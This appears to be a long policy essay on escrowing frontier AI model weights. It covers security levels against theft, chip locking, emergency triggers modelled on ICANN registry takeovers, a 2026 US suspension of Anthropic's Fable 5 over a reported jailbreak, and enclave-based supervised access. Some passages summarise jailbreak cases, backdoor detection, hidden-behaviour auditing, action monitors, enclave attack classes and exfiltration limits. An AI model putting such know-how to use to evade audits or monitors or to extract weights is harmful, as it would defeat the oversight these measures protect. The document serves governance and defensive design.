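Splitting the key does not protect weights once they are decrypted. Custodians should worry most about theft by foreign governments. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 organised criminals and insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should withstand those states' top-priority operations.

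For level 5, Thiergart and colleagues imagine the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft standard, which covers only the measures that take longest to prepare, includes these requirements:

- The network has no connection to the outside world.
- Systems that handle the weights sit in a separate enclave inside it and run only tested and signed code.
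- Rooms have shielding against radio leaks and no wireless devices, and two cleared people must be present at all times.
- Sensitive operations on the weights need two people's approval, enforced if possible by splitting a key between them.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave.

The speed limit is especially useful because it slows a theft even if nobody notices it. At an illustrative limit of one megabit per second, copying the 2.1 terabytes of a model the size of Mistral Large 4 would take 194 days, compared with 28 minutes on the fast connection considered earlier. A custodian under the same limit would have to release a deposit by sending encrypted drives by courier.

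Developers don't appear to be close to level 5. When Anthropic activated its stricter "ASL-3" protections in May 2025, it excluded from their scope states that specifically target the company. The task force behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding to. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer are among the acknowledged contributors, so the target presumably reflects what the companies think is possible.

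More recent statements are mostly about plans. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all regard secure enclaves as essential for protecting their most capable models, but that there is a substantial gap between demonstrations and working products. The paper discloses that some of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. The chips are part of the problem. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the security features of Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on a separate processor, and manufacturers do not claim to protect against physical attacks.

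Weights are easier for a custodian to protect than for a developer, as long as the deposit stays sealed. A developer has to protect weights that thousands of chips are using, while a custodian can keep an encrypted drive in a safe with no network connection. A custodian with a good vault could therefore protect its copy better than the developer protects the original. This advantage disappears when somebody opens the deposit to run the model, because the machines that run it then need the same protections as the developer's.

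### Locking weights to particular chips

Model locking, mentioned earlier as a way to slow deployment, could also preserve some control over an escrowed model after the escrow is opened. It ties the weights to chips that need an outside key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a version in which a secure processor sits between each AI chip and the rest of the machine and encrypts any weights that leave the chip. Several parties might have to authorise the key together.

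*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that weights might be encrypted so that only specific devices can decrypt them, which could restrict a model to machines with particular safeguards. In an escrow scheme, the authority could receive a copy that runs only on chips named in the agreement, so an official who took a second copy home could not use it on other hardware.

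Such chips are not yet on the market. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* estimates that model locking needs another one to five years of research. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought developers could probably design and test one type of secure processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues listed a tamper-proof module for weights as something the field still needs to develop.

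Other researchers lock the model after training. *LLA* (2025) adjusts the weights to match a secret key, which the chip uses to control the order of certain values passing through the model. With the wrong key, the values are shuffled and the output is much worse. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, tie models to chip characteristics, such as how many clock cycles arithmetic takes. They aim to make unauthorised use inconvenient and accept that a thief could still use the model after major adjustments. This would discourage a casual copier, but a state that had gone to the trouble of stealing the weights would probably make the adjustments.

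Locking the weights to approved chips also makes the deposit depend on hardware that wears out. If the chips fail or their maker goes out of business, the authority could have the weights and every key share and still be unable to run the model. The custodian would need to store spare chips or keep a second encrypted copy without the chip lock. That copy would need stronger protection because a thief could run it anywhere.

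## Who may declare an emergency, and on what grounds

Splitting a key protects a deposit only if the holders know when to hand over their shares, which the trigger defines. A commercial escrow agreement can simply name a bankruptcy filing as the trigger, but an agreement about AI emergencies has to settle at least eight things in advance.

| Part of the trigger | If the deposit opens too easily | If it opens too slowly |
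|---|---|---|
| Event: what must have happened | Officials use it in ordinary disputes | A new kind of emergency does not qualify |
| Standard of proof: how sure the decider must be | A rumour is enough | Proof arrives after the damage |
| Who may ask | Any agency can try its luck | The one permitted official is on a plane |
| Who decides | The authority approves its own request | A committee cannot agree |
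| Time allowed for the decision | Nobody checks the evidence | The harm continues during the hearing |
| Scope: what the authority may then do | One emergency exposes every model | The authority has to come back for a second order |
| Expiry | Temporary access becomes permanent | Access ends in mid-emergency |
| Appeal | A wrong order stands | The developer can stall |

### False alarms and late action

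The standard of proof can be worked out roughly. Let p be the chance that the emergency is real, B the loss that opening the deposit would then avert, and C the cost of opening it for nothing. On average, opening is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (B + C).

Suppose, with invented figures, that opening the deposit for a short supervised session saves $900 million in a real emergency and costs $100 million if there is no emergency. The authority should then act once it is more than 10% sure that the emergency is real. If officials would receive the files themselves, and the danger of a leak raised the cost of opening the deposit needlessly to $900 million, the authority should be more than 50% sure. A short supervised session can therefore rest on weaker evidence than a release of the files.

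The event that triggers emergency access can be defined by a measurement, such as hours of downtime, or left to somebody's judgement. Measurements are quick to check and apply equally to all companies, whether or not officials like them. But they cover only what the drafters foresaw, and someone can deliberately cause the reading that triggers access. Relying on judgement works better for unforeseen events, but it also makes it easier to declare an emergency on a pretext.

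A court can approve an opening beforehand or review it afterwards. Suppose an authority makes ten requests, six for real emergencies and four for false alarms. If a judge takes 12 hours to decide, and each real emergency does another $100 million of damage in that time, waiting costs $600 million. If the judge approves all the real requests and rejects three of the false ones, each of which would have cost $500 million, prior approval saves $1.5 billion, more than the delay costs. If the judge took three days and the damage grew at the same rate, waiting would cost $3.6 billion, and it would be better to review the opening afterwards.

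Whether officials should be able to act before getting approval also depends on whether a mistake can be undone. The EU's interim measures and the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders let officials restrict a model before the case is fully argued, and the model can return to the market if they were wrong. Nobody can reliably recall weights after a leak, so the case for requiring prior approval is stronger for emergency access to weights.

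### How ICANN takes over a failed registry

ICANN, which manages the internet's root key, also runs an escrow and emergency takeover system for registries, the companies that keep the master list of names under an internet ending such as .web. If a registry failed, people with names under its ending could lose their websites and email. ICANN therefore makes registries deposit their registration data with an escrow agent and keeps substitute operators under contract.

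ICANN's *Registry Agreement* (2026) for .web, made with Verisign on 22 July, requires the registry to follow the escrow procedures within 14 days of .web entering the root directory. If a service failure reaches an emergency threshold, ICANN "may" appoint an emergency operator. The registry can resume operating .web once it has satisfied ICANN that the failure won't recur and has paid the reasonable costs of the takeover. The registry must also set aside money in advance to keep basic functions running if the agreement ends. An AI escrow would need a similar fund, since running a large model costs far more than storing it.

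Law Insider's *Emergency Thresholds* reproduces the limits from ICANN's contracts:

| Service | What it does | Emergency threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DNS | Directs people to sites under the ending | 4 hours' downtime in a week |
| DNSSEC | Lets computers detect forged answers | 4 hours' downtime in a week |
| EPP | Lets retailers register and change names | 24 hours' downtime in a week |
| RDAP-RDDS | Shows registration details, formerly through Whois | 24 hours' downtime in a week |
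| Data escrow | Keeps the backup copy | Any of several listed conditions for releasing the deposit |

The limits are shorter for failures that cause harm sooner. Websites can stop working soon after DNS fails, while a day without new registrations is mostly an inconvenience.

ICANN must also give an early warning. When a failure reaches 10% of the emergency threshold (24 minutes for DNS), it must contact the registry's emergency staff with evidence of the failure, according to contract text on Law Insider. The two sides then look for the fault together, including in ICANN's own monitoring. This can catch false alarms with little effort, and a weight escrow could copy it by requiring the authority to contact the developer before going to a judge.

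Reaching a threshold does not start a takeover automatically. An ICANN official called the Event Director provides "the human decision check", in the words of Law Insider's *Event Director Sample Clauses*. The handover then follows a set order, described in ICANN's slides and in ICANN's *Emergency Back-End Registry Operator Agreement* (2019), a contract with the Canadian registry CIRA that ran until 2024:

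1. The Event Director signs an activation order and sends it to the emergency operator. The order is void if the operator does not respond within an hour.
2. The operator obtains the zone file, which connects names to servers, and prepares to answer queries.
3. ICANN arranges a change to the root directory, which sends queries to the new operator.
4. ICANN asks the escrow agent for the deposit, decrypts it and re-encrypts it for the operator.
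5. The operator loads the data, checks it against the zone file and restores the remaining services. It then begins making escrow deposits of its own.

Websites can therefore come back before anyone opens the deposit. An AI emergency plan could also work in stages. For instance, a hospital could move to a weaker open model while the court considers the request for the better one.

CIRA had to pass an inspection before ICANN could activate it, and its contract provided for yearly exercises after that. The contract also required ICANN to announce each appointment publicly and CIRA to destroy personal data within 90 days after an order ended. ICANN (2011) told companies interested in the work that emergency operators cannot see escrowed data until a registry has failed and ICANN has scheduled a takeover.

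When a domain registry fails, ICANN measures the outage, declares the emergency and decrypts the escrowed data. Weight escrow should not give all three roles to one body. The arrangement is acceptable for ICANN partly because its thresholds are public and partly because a leaked list of domain owners is far less dangerous than a leaked model.

### What the actual takeovers were like

By July 2024, ICANN had taken over seven domain endings with about 1,800 registered names in total, according to figures from Domain Incite, a trade news site. Nearly all of those names belonged to .desi, which failed in 2023. Nominet, the UK registry, ran all seven endings. The system had therefore never been used to rescue a large registry. Under ICANN's rules, the Event Director can relax the operators' service commitments in a "Catastrophic Event", such as many registries failing at once.

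The first takeover was of .wed in December 2017, and its owner, Atgron, wanted it to happen. Atgron had tried to sell wedding websites for about $50 a year, with a renewal fee of $30,000 after the second year, and was down to 39 names. Its contract with the company that ran its systems was about to expire. According to Domain Incite, Atgron switched off Whois for a week to reach the threshold for a takeover, so that ICANN would keep its customers' names working. The case shows how easily the party being measured can set off a measurable trigger.

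ICANN did the opposite with .gdn, which had around 11,000 names. The registry's Whois service was down for longer than the 24-hour limit in 2021 and for about 36 hours in a later incident. ICANN sent breach notices but did not take over. Under the contract it "may" take over, so it was free not to, and this was probably sensible because the websites still worked. But a registry could not have predicted ICANN's response from the published threshold.

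Takeovers can also last much longer than planned. ICANN's *FAQ About Emergency Back-end Registry Operators (EBERO)* gives a goal of 12 months but no fixed limit. Nominet was still running .wed in July 2024, more than six years after taking over. Atgron caused part of the delay by fighting the termination of its contract through mediation and arbitration until October 2020.

Nominet reports that the takeover of .nowruz in July 2024 was the first to keep DNSSEC intact, and credits close cooperation with ICANN and the outgoing DNS provider. An authority that opened a model deposit against the developer's wishes would have to do without similar help from the developer.

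### Which thresholds would work for AI models

Downtime is the easiest trigger to apply to AI models, because an outside monitor could send a model test requests and count the hours without an answer. But if Fable 5 had been in escrow with a 24-hour limit, the US government's order, which kept it offline for 19 days, would have set off the trigger on the second day. The government could then have claimed a copy of the model because of an outage it had caused. A downtime trigger therefore needs an exception for outages caused by the party claiming the model.

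Escrow failures carry over almost unchanged as grounds for declaring an emergency. If a developer misses a scheduled deposit, or a custodian cannot prove that it still has the file, anyone can verify the fault. However, the right response would usually be an inspection or a new deposit rather than opening the escrow.

Jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), theft and loss of control are much harder to measure, and none has an agreed numerical threshold at which it becomes an emergency. The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about this.

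### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, says the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

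The order covered only foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect nationality data, so American customers might keep their access under a second order of this kind.

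This was an order about access. The government did not ask for the weights, and there is no sign that it received them.

### Two accounts of the risk

The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He also said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An unnamed White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

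Anthropic described a narrow technique that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the few vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known. In its statement that evening, the company did not mention refusing a request to withdraw the model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's later tests, several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. The post also acknowledges, as the first statement did not, that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

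These tests favour Anthropic's account, although the company was testing its own claims. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council. If much weaker models could do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that capability from attackers. Still, officials had to decide on 12 June without the results of two weeks of testing. They could reasonably have worried that a technique that worked on one task would work on more harmful ones.

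In *Who pulls the plug* (2026), the British law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that Anthropic contradicts itself by calling its model uniquely dangerous and then saying that a jailbreak of it offers nothing special. Both claims can be true, because a model can have dangerous abilities that a particular jailbreak does not reach. The firm's milder point, that Anthropic's defence fits poorly with its marketing, is fairer.

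### The export-control basis

The government has not published its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein thinks the government most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which let the Commerce Department send a company an "is informed" letter. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. The department had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

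Whether the regulations stretch that far depends on what counts as the export:

- **The weights** fit best, because they are a piece of technology. But customers of a hosted model never receive them, so this would mainly affect foreign employees. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.
- **Dangerous answers** might count as technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as a cyberattack tool.
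- **Using the model remotely** is the weakest fit. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

The order's legal basis was therefore weakest where it had the most effect. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over its loss of access. An escrow scheme would face the opposite problem, because the rule applies readily to weights. A US custodian might need a licence before its foreign engineers could work on a decrypted deposit.

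### How access returned

On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The Atlantic Council reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls listed Anthropic's further commitments to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so they offer little guidance to the next company.

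The order lacked most of the parts of a trigger listed in the first table, at least in public. The Commerce Department had published no criteria for the event or standard of proof, and it both made the case and decided it. The order had no published expiry date or special route of appeal. It allowed very little time and covered every foreign user of the model, whatever they were using it for.

### The reforms that followed

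The Atlantic Council proposes that the Commerce Department publish criteria for restricting a model and that Congress then write them into law. The criteria would cover the capabilities that trigger a review, how severe a flaw must be, the notice period and the route of appeal. Before suspending public access, the executive would need a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". It would have to send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless renewed on new evidence.

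The time limits would work well for escrow. Requiring a finding of ongoing harm would sometimes delay action too long, because no one could act against a stolen model until the thief had used it.

The proposal would also have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess the model, and the export-control bureau could act only on the center's written finding. Splitting these roles is better than giving both to one office, but both offices belong to the Commerce Department, and a secretary determined to act could pressure either. The Atlantic Council adds that review should not depend on information companies volunteer, because that may lead them to stop volunteering it.

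Anthropic also wants a legal process. Days before the order, its chief executive had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. The company is now drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its June proposal scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools
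- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone else could find the technique

This proposal comes closest to a measurable trigger for misuse, but it does not explain how to combine the scores or which total would justify government action. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two criteria. It might score high on the others, because asking a model to fix code takes little skill. The proposal also comes from companies that future orders might target, so a public body should set the final threshold.

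### A specimen trigger clause

A clause for opening a weight deposit might read as follows. The casualty and damage figures come from the FRONTIER Act, and the 48-hour report comes from the Atlantic Council. The other numbers are only starting points.

1. **Event.** The authority may request access if the developer has stopped operating, or has failed for 24 hours to obey a lawful order for access to the model. The authority must also need the model to prevent an incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and no other available model can do the job in time.
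2. **Proof.** A technical body outside the authority's control finds in writing that each condition is more likely than not to be true.
3. **Request.** Only the head of the authority may ask. The request names the model and the purpose.
4. **Decision.** A duty judge decides within 12 hours, after hearing the developer if anyone can reach it. If the judge does not answer, the request goes to another judge. Silence never counts as approval.
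5. **Scope.** The authority may use the named model for the named purpose under supervision. It may not keep a copy.
6. **Expiry.** Access ends after seven days unless a judge renews it on new evidence.
7. **Appeal.** The developer may appeal at any time, but access continues unless the court suspends it.
8. **Notice.** The authority reports the opening to the legislature within 48 hours.
9. **Exception.** A developer has not disobeyed an order if the government's own actions prevented it from complying, or if the deadline was impossible to meet.

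If the developer is still operating, the authority could wait up to 36 hours before anyone starts gathering key shares. That delay is too long for responding to an attack that lasts an afternoon, but it might be acceptable for restoring a public service or investigating a longer attack, like the three-day one on Hugging Face.

### A disputed jailbreak

The clause would have kept the deposit closed in June 2026, because Anthropic was operating and had not disobeyed an order for access to the model. The government could have tested the jailbreak through Anthropic, as government testers later did with the company's safeguards.

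The clause does not settle whether the government should have switched the model off. A stop order should have its own trigger, with a lower standard of proof, because officials can reverse the order. In the earlier formula, C is smaller for a mistaken shutdown than for a leak, but it is still not trivial for a shutdown, because Anthropic put the number of people using the model in the hundreds of millions.

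### A suspected theft

Suppose a developer's monitoring shows two terabytes leaving its network overnight, and by morning attackers have locked its staff out of their systems. The transfer might be stolen weights or an unrelated backup. Investigators put the chance of theft at 30% and want to run the escrowed copy to find out what a thief could do with the model.

The clause fails here because it makes the authority wait 24 hours for a developer that has already said it cannot help, and then blocks the request because a 30% probability is less than "more likely than not". By the earlier calculation, supervised use could be justified at a probability as low as 10%. The drafters could fix this by dropping the wait when the developer confirms that it has lost access, and by requiring only reasonable grounds for a supervised session. Releasing the files would still have to meet the higher standard.

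The judge should also ask whether the attackers could have compromised the custodian. If an insider helped them at the developer, another may be helping them at the custodian, and decrypting the deposit could give them the model they failed to steal.

### A government in conflict with the developer

Suppose the authority to declare an emergency belongs to a government that is already fighting the developer in court, as the US government was with Anthropic over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label. The government could announce a secret threat, order the company to provide its model within ninety minutes for a use the company considers unlawful, and treat the refusal as grounds to open the escrow deposit.

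This is the reverse of what Atgron did with .wed, because here the party that wants the takeover causes the other side to fail. The exception for impossible deadlines would block the simplest version of this tactic. If the government allowed a week instead, the case would depend on whether the order was lawful, which a judge can decide without knowing much about AI.

The secret threat is harder to handle because a judge who hears only the government's evidence may struggle to reject a warning of mass casualties. The lower standard of proof that helps in a theft makes this problem worse. A security-cleared lawyer could argue the developer's side without showing the company the evidence. The technical body would also have to be independent of the whole executive, which rules out the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in its current form.

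## What the authority may do with an opened deposit

A judge who approves an opening still has to decide what officials may do with the model. The specimen clause allows supervised use and forbids keeping a copy, but "use" could mean anything from typing in questions to retraining the model. Deeper access can help officials answer harder questions, but it also gives a careless or dishonest official more to take away.

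### Four levels of access

| Level | What officials can do | Emergency task |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Send text and read the answers | Keep a hospital service running, or check a reported jailbreak |
| Reading internal activity | See the numbers the model calculates on the way to an answer | Find out why a model misbehaved, or whether someone sabotaged it |
| Retraining | Change the weights and test the altered model | Learn what a thief could turn the model into |
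| Taking a copy | Run, alter and copy the files on their own machines | Use the model somewhere no supervised site can serve |

Researchers usually call the first level "black-box" access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls a partial view of the model's workings "grey-box" and a full view "white-box". It counts some retraining as grey-box, because a developer can let outsiders retrain a model through an interface without showing them its internal state.

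Two of the emergency tasks discussed earlier require none of these levels of access. A stop order doesn't involve the deposit, and a custodian can preserve a model by passing the file, still encrypted, to another custodian. Running a public service requires only sending the model questions and receiving its answers, so most of the argument is about how closely investigators may examine the model.

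Retraining is riskier than reading because it creates a second model. Officials testing what a thief could do with the weights would train away the model's refusals, and a real thief would prefer that version to the original. Retraining also takes more hardware. A common method of adjusting every weight uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 1.05 trillion parameters would need 16.8 terabytes, or 120 chips with 141 gigabytes each. Training a small adapter while leaving the original weights unchanged would take far fewer chips.

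Taking a copy is hard to justify because officials who have the files can do everything else in the table without supervision, and a judge could not enforce any limit on purpose or time. The case for it is strongest at a site with no outside connection, such as an isolated military network, but even there the custodian could deliver a locked machine instead of a drive.

### What internal access reveals

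If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, officials who can only ask it questions would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing that answer. If they can read the probability the model assigns to each next word, they can calculate the chance of that answer in one pass, provided they know which answer to look for. Charnock and colleagues give this as one reason grey-box access produces more accurate estimates.

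Sabotage is harder to find by questioning the model. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger, and nobody can try every possible phrase. *AI Integrity* (2026) reports that white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box testing misses, and describes black-box methods alone as insufficient for national security. Casper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that internal access also permits stronger attacks on a model's safeguards. Some of these attacks change the model's internal values directly, and according to Charnock and colleagues they can uncover dangerous abilities that questions miss entirely.

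*AuditBench* (2026) gave AI investigators various tools for finding 14 kinds of hidden behaviour that had been trained into 56 models. Well-designed black-box tools did best overall, while white-box tools helped with some of the models. The white-box tools did less well partly because the models' raw internal data was too long and noisy for the investigators to use, so the researchers had to filter it in several stages.

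The result may not carry over to a real emergency. The researchers had implanted the behaviours by narrow retraining, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that tools that work on implanted behaviours may not work on ones that arise naturally. The result still suggests that an authority should start by questioning the model, and ask the judge for internal access if it suspects a backdoor or cannot explain what it sees. It should also prepare its tools in advance, because nobody will develop several stages of filtering during an attack.

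People who can use those tools may be hard to find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders' access to leading models is often limited to asking questions through an interface, at the developer's discretion. Few outsiders are therefore likely to have practised on the inner workings of the models an authority would most want to examine.

### Using the weights without holding them

A secure enclave would let officials use a model without giving them its files. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the hardware works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign statements that anyone can check against the manufacturer's certificates. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also makes a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, so an operator who read the memory directly would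 find only scrambled data.

The signed statement, or attestation, contains a fingerprint of the software in the enclave. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks to make before trusting the attestation. The signature must come from a genuine chip, the fingerprint must match the approved software, and the statement must include a random number that the checker has just sent. Without the random number, the operator could replay an old statement from an honest session.

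An escrow scheme could combine attestation with the threshold decryption described earlier:

1. The operator starts an enclave that contains only approved software.
2. The chip signs a statement with the software's fingerprint and a temporary public key.
3. Each key holder makes the three checks.
4. Holders who are satisfied do their part of the decryption, encrypt the result with the temporary public key and send it to the enclave.
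5. The enclave combines the results, decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and loads the model.
6. Officials send questions or approved test programs, and the enclave returns only the output the agreement allows.
7. The enclave shuts down and the chip destroys the memory key.

A weakness of threshold decryption is that the machine that combines the holders' results obtains the file key. Combining the results inside the enclave removes this weakness, because no person sees the key or the weights.

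Someone still has to read the software before approving it, because a program that sent the weights to an outside address would pass all three checks if the holders had approved it by mistake. In the system Trask and colleagues describe, both sides must approve every program before it runs. If one side wants to hide part of its code, the enclave can confirm that the hidden part uses only operations from a list of harmless ones, none of which can send data out.

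The enclave could also have a limit on outgoing data, like the one in the draft security standard. At one gigabyte a day, copying out 2.1 terabytes would take almost six years. A gigabyte still holds well over 100 million words, which is plenty for investigators who read only the model's answers.

Internal activity takes up much more space. A model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 numbers for every short piece of text, would generate 2 megabytes per piece at two bytes per number. The daily gigabyte would then cover 500 pieces, or about one page. Investigators would therefore have to run their analysis inside the enclave and take out only the findings. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes such a system, with a standard interface for internal signals and controls on what leaves the enclave. Its designers consider the enclave hardware ready for use but have not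 yet built or tested the interface.

Some cryptographic methods, such as computing on data that stays encrypted throughout, would not rely on special chips. Bicakci considers them several orders of magnitude too slow for large language models.

### The OpenMined trial

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tried out an enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. The aim was to let the Institute test a model without seeing Anthropic's weights or showing Anthropic its questions. In the trial, GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI published in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the Institute's questions.

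In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe running a test in a secure enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. A researcher first wrote the test program using fake versions of the model and data. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the program. The enclave received the model and questions over an encrypted channel, ran the program, sent the results to the researcher and shut down. Anthropic could read the program but not the questions, and the researcher could see the model's architecture but not its weights.

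*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in the enclave. OpenMined's own account gives a shorter time of 28 minutes and 3 seconds for writing, approving and running the program. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to move the files, run the test and return the results. People accounted for the other 96% or so, even with everyone on the same call and the machines already set up.

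The trial did not show that an enclave could handle a leading model. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 4 has 700 times as many. Beers and Toner expect larger models to need significant engineering but believe the basic research problems are solved. That seems optimistic, because OpenMined says researchers still have to address leaks through the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster.

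It also tested cooperation between two willing parties. Charnock and colleagues note that the method required everyone to be online at the same time, which would be impossible if the developer had collapsed. An escrow agreement would have to include advance approval of the main test programs and name an independent body to approve any others in the developer's place.

### Testing with real secrets

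Two pilots in 2026 went further by protecting confidential material. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced them for Google DeepMind on 27 August. Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps secret. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, used unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private set. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or answers.

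The protection was incomplete because AVERI had to accept some code that it could not inspect. Removing all of Google's proprietary code would have been too much work. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators had to trust the company they were testing more than the method ideally requires. In an escrow scheme, the developer would have the same objection if the authority ran the verification service. The key holders should run it themselves or choose someone independent of both the developer and the authority.

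Duddu and colleagues add a way to control what a model does while officials use it. Before each task, their KNOX system lists the tools and system operations the task requires. A monitor inside the enclave checks every action against the list and blocks anything not on it. A hospital could use such a list to let an emergency model read patient notes but not send email. The attestations slowed the system by less than 1% on an H100 chip. However, the researchers assume the models are publicly available. The monitor could also make mistakes, because a second language model judges whether actions comply with regulations.

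### Where enclaves are weak

Attacks on enclaves have exploited data left in a processor's internal buffers, faults that attackers deliberately caused, and clues such as how long a calculation takes. Manufacturers fix particular flaws, but they can't remotely fix a flaw in a chip's circuits. Much of the lowest-level software is also secret, so users have to trust the manufacturer.

Duddu and colleagues exclude attacks by someone with physical access to the machine, which is reasonable when a company rents a server from a large cloud provider. But an authority that ran an escrowed model in its own building would have that access, and the enclave is supposed to limit what the authority can do with the model. The machines should therefore be at a site that the authority doesn't control, with outside witnesses present whenever anyone opens them.

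A government may also have power over the companies involved. Trask, Messing and colleagues point out that an enclave's guarantees depend on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding against the user. Google, Microsoft, Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so the US government might be able to order a provider and a manufacturer to cooperate. A foreign developer would have good reason to worry about this, and using chips from two American manufacturers would not help.

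The largest models do not fit on one graphics chip, and *Attestable Audits* (2025) noted that enclaves using these chips could not yet spread a model across several chips. Google's pilot used one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and Trask and colleagues list clusters of many machines as future work.

### Whether an escrowed copy could be ready in time

For a 2.1-terabyte model on chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, such as Nvidia's H200, the weights alone need

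2,100 ÷ 141 = 14.9, so 15 chips.

Two ordinary servers contain 16 chips with 2,256 gigabytes of memory in total. After the weights are loaded, 156 gigabytes remain for the text the model is working on and everything else, which may be enough for a few investigators but not for a busy hospital network. A third server would be sensible. Storing each parameter in one byte would let the weights fit on a single server of eight chips, but the compressed model might behave slightly differently, which matters more to an investigator than to a hospital.

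The next table shows how long the work might take after a judge approves the opening. The times for moving and checking the file assume the speeds used earlier, 10 gigabits and one gigabyte per second, and the other times are guesses.

| Step | Prepared | Unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| Reach enough key holders | 2 hours | 1 day |
| Find machines and cleared staff | Already in place | 2 weeks |
| Move the file | 28 minutes | 28 minutes |
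| Check that the file is unchanged | 35 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Start the software and test the model | 2 hours | 3 days |
| **Total** | **About 5 hours** | **About 18 days** |

A faster connection would barely change either total. Under the specimen clause, the request could take up to 36 hours, so a prepared authority could wait about 41 hours for a working model. Because the file stays encrypted, the authority could move and check it while the judge considers the request. If it also called the key holders early, only the last two hours of work would remain after the decision. A custodian with a deliberately slow outgoing connection could keep an encrypted copy at the emergency site.

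An escrowed copy could plausibly be used in time for emergencies that last several days, but only if somebody pays for the authority to keep two or three expensive servers idle, or to hold a contract that lets it take them from other users immediately. Otherwise, escrow would be too slow for almost anything except a long investigation.

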